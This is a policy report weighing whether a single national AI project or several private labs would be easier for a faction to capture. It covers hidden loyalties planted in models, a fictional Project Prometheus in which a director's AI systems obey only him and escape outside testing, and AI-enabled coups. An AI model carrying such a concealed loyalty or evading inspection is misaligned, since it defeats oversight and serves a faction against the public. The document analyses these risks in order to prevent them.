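# Whether One National AI Project Is Easier for a Faction to Capture than Many Private Labs

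## What is being compared, and what capture means

In the United States, private companies build frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems of the moment. Some people in Washington want a single government-directed project to build these systems instead, much as the country built the atomic bomb. Most of the debate over that idea concerns the race with China, but the idea also raises a question about power at home: would a small group find it easier to take control of the country's most capable AI, and use it for its own ends, with one national project or with several private labs?

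People give three kinds of answer. Some think a single project is easier to capture because a faction would have fewer people to win over and fewer buildings to hold. Others reply that companies usually give in to government pressure, so five companies may resist little better than one agency. Still others think the number of projects matters less than how each organisation works internally, especially who can give the AI orders and who would notice. Few people are very confident in their answer. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, published *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* in 2024. The paper opposes a single project because it would concentrate power, but calls that conclusion a best guess.

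This report compares two ways of organising a country's frontier AI training. In a single project, one organisation does all of it under government direction. With separate labs, several companies do it, each with its own owners and management.

### The terms

A faction is a group, inside or outside government, that seeks control for its own ends. Its leader may be a president, an officer, an official, an executive or an owner. It can be very small. For example, a deputy minister, the commander of the guards at a data centre and the engineer who manages access to the model would form a faction if they agreed that the deputy minister alone should decide what the model does.

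Capture means gaining effective control over what a frontier AI system does and whom it serves, bypassing the people and rules that should govern it. Every step may be lawful. For example, a president might legally replace the director of a national project with a friend, who then legally cuts the list of people who may use the newest model to a dozen. If those dozen people use it to work against the president's opponents, and no auditor or legislator can see them do it, a faction has captured the system.

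In that example the faction has exclusive access, meaning a few people can use AI capabilities that nobody else can match. A faction could also rely on a hidden loyalty, a concealed disposition in the AI system to serve a particular person or group. The system would work normally for everybody else until that person or group needed it.

Ordinary government use is not capture. An agency that buys a model under a published contract, with courts and auditors able to object, has only a customer's influence. When a company complies with a government demand it could have contested, that is accommodation rather than capture, though it may be a step towards capture or just commercial caution.

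The definition is awkward to apply to a president, who is among the people who should govern a national project and so already has authority over it. A president captures the project by using it in ways that bypass Congress, the courts and the statute that set it up, and people will often disagree at the time about whether a given order does that.

Compute is the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gives a sense of the quantities. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recounts that companies had to notify the government before they trained a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The government reversed the order in January 2025. A chip that performs 10^15 of these operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach the threshold,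 while a hundred thousand such chips running at full speed would take less than twelve days. Frontier training therefore happens at a small number of very large sites, and guarding or seizing a site requires physical access to it.

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them and enough compute can run the model, even without the developer's permission. Several Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies afterward. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use these models widely and that much of the use is hard to track. American companies keep the weights of their strongest models secret, but theft remains a concern. In June 2026, an amendment before the House Rules Committee (2026) proposed that defence officials prepare strategies to protect the weights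 of advanced systems from "highly resourced adversaries, including nation-states".

Custody is physical control of the machines that train, store or run a model. One party can have custody of a model that another owns. If a company trained a model on a supercomputer at a Department of Energy national laboratory, for example, the company might legally own the weights while the laboratory's operators controlled the doors and the power supply.

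### Who might attempt it

A faction attempting capture must get past decision points, which are people or bodies that have to consent or at least not object. Possible captors differ mainly in how many of these they already control.

A sitting executive, such as a president or prime minister, starts with the most power. Presidents appoint the heads of agencies, command the armed forces and can steer public money. They would probably also appoint the director of a single project. With separate labs, a president has to use threats and inducements to influence company executives chosen by boards and shareholders. A threat or inducement that can move several companies at once is a common pressure, so their resistance is no longer independent. Forethought adds that a president has limited time, so a government can entangle itself more closely with one project than with six.

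Military or intelligence officers might act without the executive, or against it. They have armed personnel, secure networks and a professional habit of secrecy, but they lack the lawful authority to direct a company, or to direct a civilian project on their own. They will have access to capable AI under either arrangement. According to the White House's June fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the president told the national security agencies to speed up their use of AI and to adapt the best commercial and open-source systems for their missions. A single project might also give officers custody of the training site, if the government put them in charge of protecting it.

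The head of an AI organisation, whether a company's chief executive or the director of a national project, has no soldiers but does have early knowledge. Technical staff learn first what a new model can do, so a leader with a loyal technical team could have exclusive access to it before outsiders know it exists. Such a leader is also better placed than any general to order staff to build a hidden loyalty into the model. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that serious dangers can arise while a model is still in training or in use only inside the organisation, and that its developers could misuse it at that stage. Hastings-Woodhouse would have a government-led project prepare responses to emergencies that include an internal power grab.

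A faction can also be a coalition of officials and owners, in which nobody has to coerce anybody. The officials can offer contracts, chips and protection from competitors, and the owners can offer the system. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, warns of "opaque state-company bargains" and argues that a government cannot credibly be a company's shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once unless firm institutional barriers separate the roles. A board that would have fought a threat may vote for a good offer. Rivals left out of the bargain are the most likely to object, if they learn of it.

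### What the faction wants

Whether several labs are harder to capture than one project depends on how much the faction needs.

The most ambitious aim is to control every frontier developer in the country. A faction that succeeded would have exclusive domestic access to frontier AI, and no other domestic group could check its claims or respond with equal tools. Separate labs make this harder because each company adds decision points, and a single holdout would defeat the aim. They are less of an obstacle if a common pressure moves them all together. If there is only one national project, a faction that controls it has already achieved this aim.

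A faction might try to capture only the leading developer. The number of competitors then matters less than how far they are behind. If the second-best company is a month behind, it will soon have systems as good as the captured leader's, but if it is two years behind, the other companies may offer little protection while the faction acts. With separate labs, though, the lead can change hands, so the faction may spend its effort on a company that is no longer ahead by the time it needs the system.

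The smallest aim is to find one willing supplier. A faction that wants AI to sift intercepted messages or write propaganda may need only a good model, not the best one. Having many companies to approach helps the faction. If five refuse and the sixth agrees, it has a supplier, whereas a refusal by a single national project would leave it without a domestic frontier supplier. Published weights weaken even that refusal, because a faction with enough compute can run a suitable open model without anyone's permission.

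Anyone who claims that separate labs are safer therefore needs to say which of these aims the labs would frustrate. The same companies could make it very hard for a faction to gain total control but easy for it to find a willing supplier.

### From state ownership to regulated competition

Between a government laboratory and a free market lie several arrangements, and governments can mix them.

Under state ownership, a public body owns the organisation that trains the AI, and perhaps the data centres and power stations too. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* draws on the example of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal corporation that took on hydroelectric power in the American South after Congress had turned down Henry Ford's bid for government factories and a dam at Muscle Shoals. Advocates of the comparison want a larger public role in computing capacity, electricity and data, and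 in models for sensitive fields such as codebreaking.

A government could also force a merger while leaving the companies nominally private. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a possible route through the Defense Production Act, under which the president can compel companies to accept contracts for national defence and can control the distribution of materials, services and facilities essential to it. If the government used those powers to reserve the necessary compute for its own project, nobody else could carry out a frontier training run. The companies would keep their shareholders, but the result would be close to nationalisation. On Hastings-Woodhouse's reading, the text of the Act appears to allow this, though whether it would work without the approval of Congress or the courts is disputed.

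In a public-private partnership, the government and private organizations pool resources for a purpose and otherwise stay separate. A current example is the Genesis Mission. *Trump orders 'Genesis Mission' for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the president told the federal government to work with technology companies and universities to turn government data into scientific discoveries. The Department of Energy leads the work and is to build a platform from national laboratory supercomputers, secure cloud systems, AI models and federal datasets. The order, as quoted by the broadcaster TRT World, describes "a dedicated, coordinated national effort", but it is not a single project, because the companies have gone on training their own frontier models outside it.

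Contracting is looser still. The government buys a product or service, as the security agencies do when they adapt commercial systems under the June 2026 memorandum, and the seller keeps its other customers. Under regulated competition, the government sets rules and companies compete within them. Biden's order was a light version. Companies had to report their training plans and the results of certain safety tests, but officials never required them to run any specific evaluation. A heavier version might include the golden share that Kim mentions, a special holding that would let the government veto a company's decision when public safety is at risk.

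The degree of government involvement in AI and the number of projects can vary separately. The United States government owns both Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that design its nuclear weapons, and it founded Livermore in 1952 partly to give Los Alamos a competitor. It could likewise own several competing AI labs. Conversely, one company might outpace all its rivals without any government direction, leaving the country with a private monopoly. Forethought expects AI developers to work closely with the US government however many of them there are. Kalash writes that the nationalisation of AI "has already begun", referring to measures such as equity stakes, subsidies and the allocation of compute. A government can apply all of these to several companies without reducing their number.

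The number of companies selling AI can also be a misleading guide to how many organisations train the underlying models. Forethought suggests that a single project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them.

### Where the United States stood in December 2026

At the end of 2026, several American companies were training frontier AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, and no single project had absorbed them. The best-known proposal for such a project came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report annually on the security implications of trade with China. The Commission asked Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive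 domain. The trade outlet MeriTalk reported that this was the first of the Commission's 32 recommendations.

The recommendation for a "Manhattan Project-style" AGI program was milder than the secret military project its name suggests. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* highlighted long-term contracts and funding for leading AI companies, and Snider (2024), in *The New Cold War*, described the plan as a public-private partnership. Neither account implies that the companies would have to merge. The recommendation is good evidence that an official body wanted a large national effort, but much weaker evidence that it wanted one organisation to do all the training.

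On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) that Clayton would lead the group and that it would answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. The Force is meant to coordinate federal policy and, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* pointed out, is not a research laboratory. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's role.

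The 120 days began on 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, so the report should arrive around mid-February 2027. The leaders also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers, whose subjects include "model control and accountability". They discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting, but Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that Michael would build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar trouble. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate AI-related investigations and lawsuits, and the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists contact with the Force among its duties.

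None of this merges the companies. Spencer Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls for outright nationalisation, but the administration still deals with them as separate firms. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that members of the Force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December about the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls. The six companies have separate boards, but they met the same group of officials, who answer to one president and could make a demand of all six on the same afternoon.

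## The case that a single project is easier to capture

People who think a single national project is easier to capture start from the fact that its director would give one answer, whereas the six companies that met the task force in December could still have given six different ones. The fullest statements of their argument are Forethought's 2024 paper by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the same two researchers and Lukas Finnveden. An older version of the argument comes from the study of coups.

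### A centre to seize

The military historian Edward Luttwak wrote *Coup d'État*, a handbook on how coups work, in 1968. Hot Air's *Is Russia ripe for a coup?* (2022) lists his three preconditions for a coup: only a small part of the population takes part in politics, foreign powers have little influence over the country's political life, and the state has "a political center". According to The Worthy House, a book-review site, a country fails the last condition if it is a collection of regional powers under a weak central government. Plotters must carry out many operations at almost the same moment, which gets harder the more places they have to take.

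Luttwak thinks about control in physical terms. He told Baskin (2022), in an interview for The Point, that the leaders of a coup in the United States would have to seize the Pentagon first. He also said that governments protect themselves by keeping mobile army units far from the capital and by splitting the national security command among the army, navy and air force, each with its headquarters in a separate building.

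If a government put all frontier AI into one project, the training sites, model weights and staff who grant access would come under one chain of command. A faction could then take control of the country's best AI by taking over that one organisation.

Luttwak was writing about states, though, and even a state with a political centre can be very hard to seize. The United States has such a centre in Washington, but he told Baskin that a coup there would fail, because state governors control the National Guard and the generals would ignore telephoned orders from an unelected intruder in the Oval Office. Non-democracies account for over 90% of coups, according to LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, so history offers little guidance on democracies like the United States.

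These protections depend on people who notice the takeover and refuse to cooperate. In *Coup d'État*, Luttwak writes that a coup in a politically passive country survives because few people react, and most officials find it safest to do nothing. Where many people follow politics, he expects them to resist even if they disliked the old government. But a faction that captured a classified AI project might meet no resistance, because few outsiders would know about it. Forethought adds that advanced AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse an unlawful order.

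### Finding a hidden loyalty

Forethought's 2025 paper puts hidden loyalties first in a short list of ways a single project would make a coup more likely. The researchers think a developer would currently find it very difficult to put a hidden loyalty into a major system without colleagues noticing, because the work takes so much skilled labour. They expect this to become easier once AI systems do most of the research and few people watch each step.

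The organisation with the most advanced AI would then know more than anyone else about how to hide a secret loyalty in an AI system and how to find one. If that organisation were the only frontier developer, outside inspectors would know far less than it did. The project could inspect itself, but its inspectors would probably rely on its own AI systems, which might have the same loyalty.

Several similarly capable labs could check one another. Researchers at one company would understand the methods available to another, and they would have a commercial reason to expose misconduct. Their AI systems could also monitor each other in important settings. For example, if one company's system managed military supplies, another company's could check its orders and report any that seemed to favour a particular general.

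The 2025 paper illustrates the danger with a fictional Project Prometheus. In the story, the United States merges its frontier AI work in 2030 under a director who replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him. He has them build the same loyalty into every later system, including those that run military equipment. Outside testers fail to detect this loyalty because nobody else has comparable AI. The story shows how the steps could fit together, but it is not evidence that a real director would manage them all.

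Rivals would have the expertise to find a hidden loyalty, but they might not have the access. A proper search may require the model's internal workings and training data, which companies keep from their competitors. A rival can test a product on sale, but it can't examine a system that another company uses only internally. A regulator or a large customer would still have to insist that the company let outside experts in. Several labs could supply those experts, as long as no lab is so far ahead that the others can't understand its work.

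Forethought also thinks that a private company's chief executive may find it especially easy to demand obedient AI systems, which could then install a hidden loyalty. Having separate labs improves the chance of catching a hidden loyalty, but it may also increase the number of attempts, because each lab has a chief executive who might try.

### Keeping the best systems inside

A company that holds back its best model risks losing customers to a competitor with an equally good one. A single project has no competitor, so its director could reserve the newest system for a dozen people without losing any sales. Forethought argues that this would also weaken everyone outside the project. For example, an opposition party with a two-year-old model would have trouble countering a propaganda campaign planned by a much better system.

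The delay matters because developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI starts to speed up AI research, a few months could make an enormous difference in capability. Forethought suggests that centralisation could give one project a lead of many years.

However, competition pushes developers least to share the capabilities that a faction would most want. The same researchers expect developers to withhold advanced hacking and weapons research from the public for safety reasons, however many developers there are. Adam Thierer recounts in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Anthropic, despite facing competition, has already held back its Claude Mythos model because it considered the model too powerful for immediate public release.

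Competition can prevent exclusive access even when companies don't sell their most powerful systems. If two companies each have an equally powerful hacking system, a faction that controls one company still faces the other. The other company could find and repair the weaknesses that the faction hoped to use, and wanting to protect its own networks would be reason enough to do so.

### One president's attention

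Forethought pointed out in 2024 that a president's time is limited: "there's only one President". Capture may take much more detailed work than sending the same letter to five chief executives. Someone has to decide who may use the newest model, remove an obstructive head of security and find out who keeps the access records. A president with a loyal director could follow all this every week at one project. At five companies, the president would need deputies, any of whom might object, talk to a journalist or pursue their own aims.

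Closer government attention also gives the project resources unrelated to AI and makes the project and the government less independent of each other. A project that gets its whole budget from the government would have much more trouble refusing a demand than a company with many customers, which might survive losing a government contract.

A faction's limited attention does little to protect companies when it can make the same demand of all of them, such as dropping a particular restriction on government use. The argument from limited attention is more convincing when the faction needs continuous control over what an AI system does.

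### Depending on one supplier

If only one project trained frontier AI, every agency that wanted the most capable systems would depend on it. A single hidden loyalty or security flaw could then affect intelligence services, civilian departments and the armed forces at once. Forethought calls this a single point of failure. If the government had several suppliers, officials who began to distrust one system could switch to another while they investigated.

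To be independent, the suppliers would have to use AI from different projects. If a defence ministry bought drones from four manufacturers that all used the same project's AI to design and pilot them, that project could compromise all four manufacturers' drones. The 2025 paper therefore recommends that several AI projects, as well as several manufacturers, contribute to military systems.

Splitting a country's autonomous weapons among several AI suppliers might not prevent a coup, because coups have succeeded with very small forces. Time's *How to Seize a Country* reports that 500 soldiers from an army of 10,000 (5%) overthrew the government of Ghana, and that 3,500 men from an army of 600,000 (about 0.6%) put General Park Chung Hee in power in South Korea. If five suppliers each ran a fifth of the weapons, a faction that controlled one supplier would control a far larger share of them than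 either group of plotters had of its army.

But a small force needs the rest of the army to stand aside. War on the Rocks describes the scholar Singh's argument that both sides in a coup want to rule the country without ruining it, so they often avoid heavy fighting, and the side that seems to be losing usually surrenders or flees. Autonomous weapons might keep fighting where soldiers would hold back. The other four suppliers' systems would offer protection only if someone with lawful authority could order them to act in time.

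### Whether competition is harder to undo

A government could build safeguards into a single project, such as outside oversight and limits on its legal powers. Forethought objects that these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon.

Suppose a national project's charter requires it to let independent auditors examine every new model, but a new director decides the auditors are too slow and stops inviting them. The project keeps its budget, its staff keep their jobs, and no competitor takes its place. By contrast, a company that withholds a good product loses revenue even if its chief executive is on good terms with the government. Customers impose that penalty without agreeing on a rule or persuading a court to enforce it.

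But competition depends on policy too. Officials could stop enforcing antitrust law, direct scarce chips to a favoured company or, if the courts accepted it, use the Defense Production Act to reserve compute for one project. A government willing to ignore a project's charter may also be willing to do these things.

Ending competition between labs would be much harder to hide than ending an audit inside a single project. Investors in the losing companies would see their shares fall, and thousands of employees and customers would notice, whereas a director can end an audit with a memo that only people with security clearances will read. This visibility is probably a better reason than commercial survival to think that competition would be harder to undo.

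"Policy" also covers rules of very different strength. Forethought observes that laws are hard to pass and hard to repeal, whereas a company can easily adopt or drop an internal rule. A statute that lets legislators from both parties inspect a project should last longer than a promise from its director. But in 2024 the researchers asked what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had become extremely powerful, and a statute doesn't fully answer that.

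Competition also doesn't reward every kind of good behaviour. Customers can see whether a model is fast or cheap, but most can't tell whether it has a hidden loyalty. Forethought acknowledges that companies will compete on safety only to the extent that customers want it and can recognise it. Unless trusted auditors publish their findings, a company may gain little by proving that its model has no hidden loyalty.

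### Temptation and political favour

The arguments so far mostly assume that a faction already exists. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, considers how one might form. He compares a dominant AI project to the ring in Tolkien's novels, which corrupts the people who try to use it. He suggests that people behave well partly because others reward them for it and punish them when they don't. Once an organisation is powerful enough, it no longer needs those rewards, and its leaders may hear less criticism because subordinates are afraid to give it.

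He adds that an organisation that seems likely to become very powerful will attract people who want power. If so, a single project could begin with well-meaning leaders, and a faction could form in it later. He thinks several projects would help because they could punish one another's misconduct, though they might also collude. He says the essay is deliberately one-sided, and he leaves open whether a single project might still be the best choice available.

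Thierer, who writes for a think tank that favours free markets, is more worried about political favouritism. He expects companies wholly or partly owned by the government to spend their effort on pleasing officials, and decisions about a model's design and permitted answers to become political. He cites OECD reports that state-owned enterprises are vulnerable to patronage and can become channels for political finance. He thinks having several competing models protects the public against any one group controlling information.

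Thierer's recent examples are better evidence that governments abuse control than that having more companies prevents it. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open, even though U.S. Steel is one of several companies in its industry. He also describes the chair of the Federal Communications Commission threatening broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war, and the chair could threaten all of them even though there are many.

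### Who would have to agree

Imagine that a country could have either one national project or five private firms. A faction would face roughly these decision points:

| Decision point | One national project | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | One director, probably a presidential appointee | Five chief executives, whom separate boards choose |
| Budget holders | Congress and the department that runs the project | Each firm's investors, lenders and customers, sometimes including the government |
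| Access managers | One team that decides who may use the newest model | Five teams, each controlling only its own firm's models |
| Site operators | One organisation's operators and guards, perhaps at several sites | Operators and guards at each firm's sites, some of which firms may share |
| Boards | Possibly none, or one that the government appoints | Five boards, though some may defer to a founder |
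| Controlling owners | The state, usually through the executive branch | Founders or large shareholders, where anyone has enough votes to control the firm |
| Cloud providers | None if the project owns all its computers | One or more for each firm that rents computers, with some serving several firms |
| Regulators | Agencies that may answer to the same president as the project | Often the same agencies for all five firms |
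| Courts | Judges, if someone with the right to sue brings a case | The same judges, with five firms that could bring cases |

A president would already control much of the middle column, but would still have to win over or get around the legislators who approve the budget, the access managers, the site operators and the judges. With five firms, the president would also have to win over or get around several chief executives, boards and owners.

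Having five firms instead of one project doesn't multiply the number of decision points by five, because the same regulators and courts would deal with every firm, and a shared cloud provider could give a faction influence over several firms at once.

A chief executive who wanted to capture their own firm would have to win over about as many colleagues as the director of a national project, even if four other firms existed. The other firms would make the captured firm less useful, because they would have competing systems and could raise the alarm. In both cases, the number of people to win over may also fall over time. Forethought expects AI systems to take over much of the work inside AI companies, and a faction doesn't need to persuade engineers who have been replaced by obedient systems.

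### How confident the researchers are

Forethought presents the 2024 paper as a rough research note and says it is very unclear whether centralisation would be good or bad overall. It is more confident that a single project would concentrate power, but the increase could be massive or slight, depending on how well the government designed the project and how concentrated power would become without it. If two companies would soon dominate the field anyway, merging them would change less than merging six equal competitors.

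They list several ways their opposition to a single project could be wrong. Someone might design a project with reliable safeguards, although they had not seen a convincing plan. A single project might also be the only way to protect the model weights well enough against foreign theft. It would probably have fewer security systems to defend and more government help, though it would also attract more determined attackers. Strong defences against theft of the weights would do little to stop a faction whose members already had access to them.

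The choice also depends on how a person weighs capture against other dangers. The 2024 paper puts the chance of catastrophe from AI systems that pursue the wrong goals below 10%, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks that danger is much greater, and that a single project would reduce it, might reasonably accept a higher risk of capture.

They do not accept that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs should reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If training a frontier system cost $100 billion and the market for such systems were worth $250 billion, two developers could split the market equally and each earn more than it spent. Antitrust law also discourages monopoly.

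Forethought takes a firmer position in its 2025 paper, saying that a sole frontier project would make the risk of an AI-enabled coup significantly higher and advising governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks. This judgement is about AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and hacking, which the researchers considered far beyond the systems of April 2025. They also think that even with several similarly capable companies, there would be a serious risk that executives or senior officials could seize power. In 2024, they wrote that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement seemed much larger than the difference between having one project and having several.

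## The case that separate companies offer little protection

Forethought prefers several labs to one, but even its researchers think executives or officials might seize power in a country with several. Some critics doubt that separate companies protect anybody. People often conflate three of their claims: that a chief executive can capture their own firm, that a government can direct every firm without merging them, and that a faction may need only the leading firm. These claims can lead to opposite policies, because someone who mainly fears executives may want the government to take charge of AI, while someone who mainly fears a president may want it to stay out.

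### Company leaders as a threat

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote both Forethought papers, worries about executives as well as presidents. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), he told Daniel Filan that few checks on the chief executives of AI companies work in practice. He thinks these executives will quite likely use their AI to gain somewhat more influence. As an example, he said Elon Musk was altering the chatbot Grok's instructions to make it promote political views Musk liked. Davidson was less sure that an executive would try something as extreme as building a hidden loyalty into an AI.

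Companies have rarely seized countries. Davidson mentioned the fruit company behind the phrase "banana republic", which arranged a military coup in a poor country, but he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to take power. An arms manufacturer needs soldiers to operate the weapons, and governments buy from several manufacturers, which would have to collude to take power. AI could remove both obstacles if weapons no longer needed soldiers and at most three companies supplied the AI that ran them.

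An executive could get exclusive access to a new model more easily than a president could, because the company has it by default, whereas a president would have to interfere in the model's development. But a president can say openly that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief. An executive would have to hide a model's loyalty to them, and somebody might discover it years later by running a new test on a stored copy.

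### Who can remove the person in charge

A board that can dismiss a chief executive is a decision point only if the chief executive doesn't control the board, and Musk controls SpaceX's. The company has acquired xAI, the developer of Grok. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported that Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before it sold shares to the public in June. The sale did little to reduce his control. Fortune (2026) reported that fund overseers who objected to the arrangement calculated he would keep 79% of the votes with 42% of the equity. JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026) gave a figure above 82%, based on a later version of the prospectus.

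Musk gets this power from a special class of shares. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended filing with the securities regulator, these shares let him elect a majority of the board, and he also elects the other directors as long as he holds most of the combined votes. Only holders of the special shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, so, as the fund overseers pointed out, he would have to vote against himself to lose his job. The board and shareholders could not stop him, though engineers could still refuse to help him and courts or regulators could intervene.

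Anthropic divides power among more people. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) put that majority at four of the seven when the shares began trading in November. The seven co-founders together hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Public shareholders cannot outvote either group. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces parts of this design to other companies whose founders wanted to raise money without giving up control.

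Anthropic's trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and would have to elect directors who were willing to do so (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and expects the founders to run the company until enough of them leave.

A chief executive who wanted to capture Anthropic would therefore need more allies than Musk would need at SpaceX. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the founders' share, so Amodei can't use it alone. But an outside faction could try to win over the trust, which is meant to have only five trustees. If they decide by simple majority, a president who won over three could change most of the board. In that case the founders' ability to overrule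 the trust would protect the company.

According to the filing, the trust's share might end up with someone who doesn't accept the company's mission. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors would still have to follow the rules on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. But those rules require directors to balance investors' interests against the company's mission and the interests of other people, so a captured board could easily claim to be complying.

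OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 showed that a board with formal authority to dismiss a chief executive may be unable to make the dismissal last. The board dismissed Sam Altman, accusing him of being "not consistently candid in his communications". The dismissal was brief (Ackerman 2026, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*), and Altman still runs the company. Such a board is a weak defence against a leader who has begun to misuse the company's AI. However, a faction that had taken over the board would have had the same difficulty, because controlling the directors' votes wasn't enough to control the company.

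These facts support the claim that an executive could capture their own firm with little resistance from shareholders. They are weaker evidence about employees, who may notice a plot before any director does. Founder control can also protect a company from outsiders. If a president persuaded every SpaceX investor except Musk to demand a new chief executive, Musk would still outvote them. But a president who persuaded Musk would not need the other investors.

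### Aschenbrenner's chain of command

If companies can't restrain their own leaders, the government might do it for them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at an AI lab, argued this in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, before superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) arrived.

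He expected something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the labs and the big cloud providers. The government wouldn't necessarily employ the researchers. The leading labs would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will at first be the most powerful military weapon in existence. Democracies have decided that elected governments should control such weapons. But if private labs build superintelligence, their chief executives will command it, and he thinks one of them could plausibly overthrow the government. The executive wouldn't need the staff's cooperation, because AI would by then have replaced most of them. He also fears that unvetted employees could misuse the systems unnoticed.

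The government, he argues, has restraints that have lasted for hundreds of years, including the constitution, the courts and the custom that generals refuse illegal orders. The special governance structures of AI labs, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He adds that the American military could already seize power if it wanted to, and nobody tries to prevent that by giving private companies their own nuclear arsenals.

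This is a good argument against leaving superintelligence to a chief executive nobody can remove. It is less convincing when the threat is a president, because AI that has replaced most of a lab's staff may also have replaced the soldiers who could refuse an illegal order. Davidson told Filan he couldn't be confident that the Constitution, read line by line, would forbid a robot army that obeyed only the president.

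The historical record is also worse than Aschenbrenner's "hundreds of years" suggests. Davidson agrees that mature democracies resist military coups well, but he thinks they have recently looked much weaker against elected leaders who remove the checks on their power one at a time, citing Hungary and Venezuela. A president who captured a national AI project could proceed the same way, replacing officials and narrowing access without using troops.

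Aschenbrenner recognises part of the problem. He notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and says the country should probably not repeat that. He would involve Congress in a national AI project and suggests requiring the Senate to confirm its key officials, but he admits that hardly anyone has worked out how the project's checks and balances would operate. He claims that a government project is inevitable and leaves open whether it will be a good one.

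Much of what he wants would not require a merger. Elected officials could have lawful authority over several labs, as they already do over the two rival laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. His other reasons for combining the labs are mostly about speed and secrecy. He thinks that private companies probably can't protect their model weights from a determined Chinese effort to steal them, and that competing labs would struggle to agree to slow down for safety.

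### Ackerman's case for confiscation

Spencer Ackerman also wants to take AI away from company leaders, but he argues from the political left. In his column of 30 October 2026, he described AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs. He wrote that the public can't see inside the labs and so can't tell whether their leaders are building something that could end humanity or exaggerating its power to attract investors.

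He also objected to companies helping to write the rules that would restrain them. He said Anthropic was promoting a bill under which regulators would block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

Some readers took the column as a call for a bailout, so Ackerman published a longer version on 2 November to correct them. France paid large sums to the owners of the industries it nationalised in the 1980s, but Ackerman wants the owners of AI companies to get nothing. He calls this "a sovereignty question" and suggests using the Defense Production Act to seize the companies.

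In August, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the market had turned OpenAI and Anthropic into the kind of corporation their founders had feared. They recall that the founders worried about what companies like Google and Meta would do with AI, and set up labs that they said the public could trust. If Schneier and Sanders are right, a founder's good intentions, even sincere ones, are poor protection against capture.

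Confiscation would remove the owners as possible captors, but someone else would get their power. The Defense Production Act gives its powers to the president, who could appoint the new managers of whatever the government seized. A faction inside the White House could use Ackerman's method as easily as a movement that wanted to put AI under public control. The proposal reduces the risk of capture only if the law that follows the seizure gives Congress, the courts or the public some authority over the new managers.

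### Control without a merger

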